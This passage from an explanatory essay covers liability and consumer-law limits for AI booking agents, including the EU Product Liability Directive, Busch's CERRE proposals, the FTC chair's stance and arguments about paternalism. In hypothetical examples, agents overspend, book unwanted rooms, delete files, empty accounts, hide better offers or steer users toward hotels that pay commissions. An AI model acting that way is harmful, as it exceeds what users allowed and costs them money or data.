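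This rule could also lead providers to ask the user to approve every purchase so that they don't have to pay for overspending. She would then be back to clicking through permission prompts. To discourage this, the law could hold the provider responsible even after she approves a purchase if the prompt did not show that the purchase went over her limit.

### When the software itself is defective

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract.

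The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. It does not compensate purely financial losses, so it would not help with the unwanted hotel room. A user might therefore have a claim if her agent deleted her family photographs, but she would need some other law if it emptied her savings account. In the United States, PYMNTS reports, lawyers expect claims that an agent had a defective design or inadequate safeguards. American courts also often reject such claims when the only loss is money.

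### Rules for a human at a screen

In a July 2026 study for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, Busch argues that EU consumer law assumes a human buyer. For example, a website must show a clearly labelled button that the customer uses to explicitly acknowledge that she has to pay. There is no button when an agent orders through a direct connection between computers, and Busch finds it unclear whether the agent can give this acknowledgement for the user.

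If a seller does not properly obtain the acknowledgement, the contract does not bind the consumer. This rule covers plane tickets, so on a strict reading, the Lisbon user could back out of any ticket her agent bought without her. That would protect her from mistakes, but it would also give airlines good reason to refuse agents altogether.

Busch recommends stronger design requirements for agents that complete purchases without a human check. He also suggests "circuit-breakers", which would require a human to confirm purchases above a certain value or in certain categories. These are also permission prompts, but they would be rare and involve large sums, so people may take them more seriously. He proposes eventually building consumer rights into the protocols that agents use to trade, so that software could enforce those rights automatically.

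The study is a legal analysis and offers no evidence on how these ideas would work. CERRE's members include regulators and companies, and the series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which might sell such agents or deal with them. CERRE says these companies bear no responsibility for the contents. However, some of Busch's proposals would add to companies' duties.

Busch hopes the EU will fill the most serious gaps through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned reform of consumer law. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* summarizes his proposals, which include letting users override their agents and giving agents standard ways to cancel a purchase. He expected the Act to amend existing rules in places rather than replace them. As of July, the European Commission was expected to propose it in the third quarter of 2026. The European Parliament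 and the member states would then have to agree on a text before it could become law.

### The Federal Trade Commission's position

American officials say existing law already covers much of this. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an October 2026 opinion column by Zweifel-Keegan, reports on a speech by FTC chair Andrew Ferguson. Ferguson said companies are responsible for what their agents do, and criticized them for describing agents in human terms to avoid liability. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He does not think new laws are needed yet.

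This helps a user whose provider gave the agent a bad instruction, such as to favour hotels that pay commissions. It helps less when she gave the instruction herself, because Ferguson's reasoning depends on who told the tool what to do. The FTC would have to add that the company built the tool and decided how it interprets instructions.

The commission's main power over unfair practices is also limited, because it covers only substantial injuries that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. A provider might argue that the user could have avoided the 500-euro loss by setting a spending cap. But Yan's participants seldom set firm rules, so having that option is weak evidence that a user could reasonably have avoided the loss.

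### Willing users

Substantive limits can override people who understand a deal and want it. A traveller might set a strict cap, check every receipt and never have lost money through an agent. A provider would sell her a cheaper service if she accepted the risk of overspending. If the law makes the provider bear that risk whatever she signs, the provider will add 50 cents to the price of each booking. Over 40 bookings a year, she pays 20 euros for protection she does not want. Philosophers call interfering with a person for her own good paternalism, and John Stuart Mill objected to it in *On Liberty* (1859), writing that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for interference.

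One reply is that these limits bind the provider and leave the user free. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that a court can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract because it will not help one person exploit another, without claiming to know what is good for the weaker party. This is a good defence of unfair-terms law, but it does not fit the careful traveller, because nobody is exploiting her. She also loses the cheaper service, even though the law binds her provider and not her.

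Some limits protect people other than the user, and Mill accepted limits of that kind. Someone's location data can reveal where her partner sleeps, and her genetic data reveals something about her brother. She cannot consent for them. This argument supports Maryland's ban better than it supports rules about overspending, because overspending may harm only her.

The reply that covers the most cases is that users never really chose the terms. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, distinguished between stopping a voluntary choice and stopping conduct that is not substantially voluntary. Only the first overrides the person's will. Nearly all the students who joined NameDrop missed the clause about their first-born child, so a court that refused to enforce it would not be overruling a decision they had made. But this reply also fails for the careful traveller, who did read the terms.

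Lawmakers could let attentive users waive the protection by passing a test or signing a separate form. Providers would then encourage everyone to sign, as banks did with overdrafts, and most people who signed would not have thought about it. A limit that protects inattentive users therefore also has to restrict some attentive ones.

How much this matters depends on the limit. The careful traveller can ignore a withdrawal period, and unfair-terms law leaves her free to choose the price and product. A rule about losses costs her 20 euros a year. A ban can deny her something she values and cannot get elsewhere, so lawmakers should have stronger reasons for it, such as serious harm or harm to other people. It also seems fair to leave users a small share of a loss, like the $50 in American law, so they still have a reason to check their receipts.

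### What is left for the user to decide

Of the five failures of notice-and-consent, limits deal best with unread terms, because they keep an unfair clause from binding people who never read it. They also reduce companies' power to design the choice. If a provider must refund what it gained by steering users, or may not sell their data at all, it has less reason to push them to agree.

A ban on selling data also prevents some of the harm that no single decision reveals, because it works even if nobody foresees what a buyer might infer from the data. Rules about who bears losses do little against this harm, since people cannot claim for harm they never learn about. Most limits add no requests for users to click through, although circuit-breakers would add a few. Limits do not correct users' misunderstandings about their agents, but at best reduce the harm those misunderstandings cause.

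Limits also don't settle most of what an agent has to decide. The law can forbid an agent to hide a better offer, and it might make someone refund the unwanted room, but the agent still has to work out whether this traveller would rather stay next to the conference centre or pay a little more to stay by the river.
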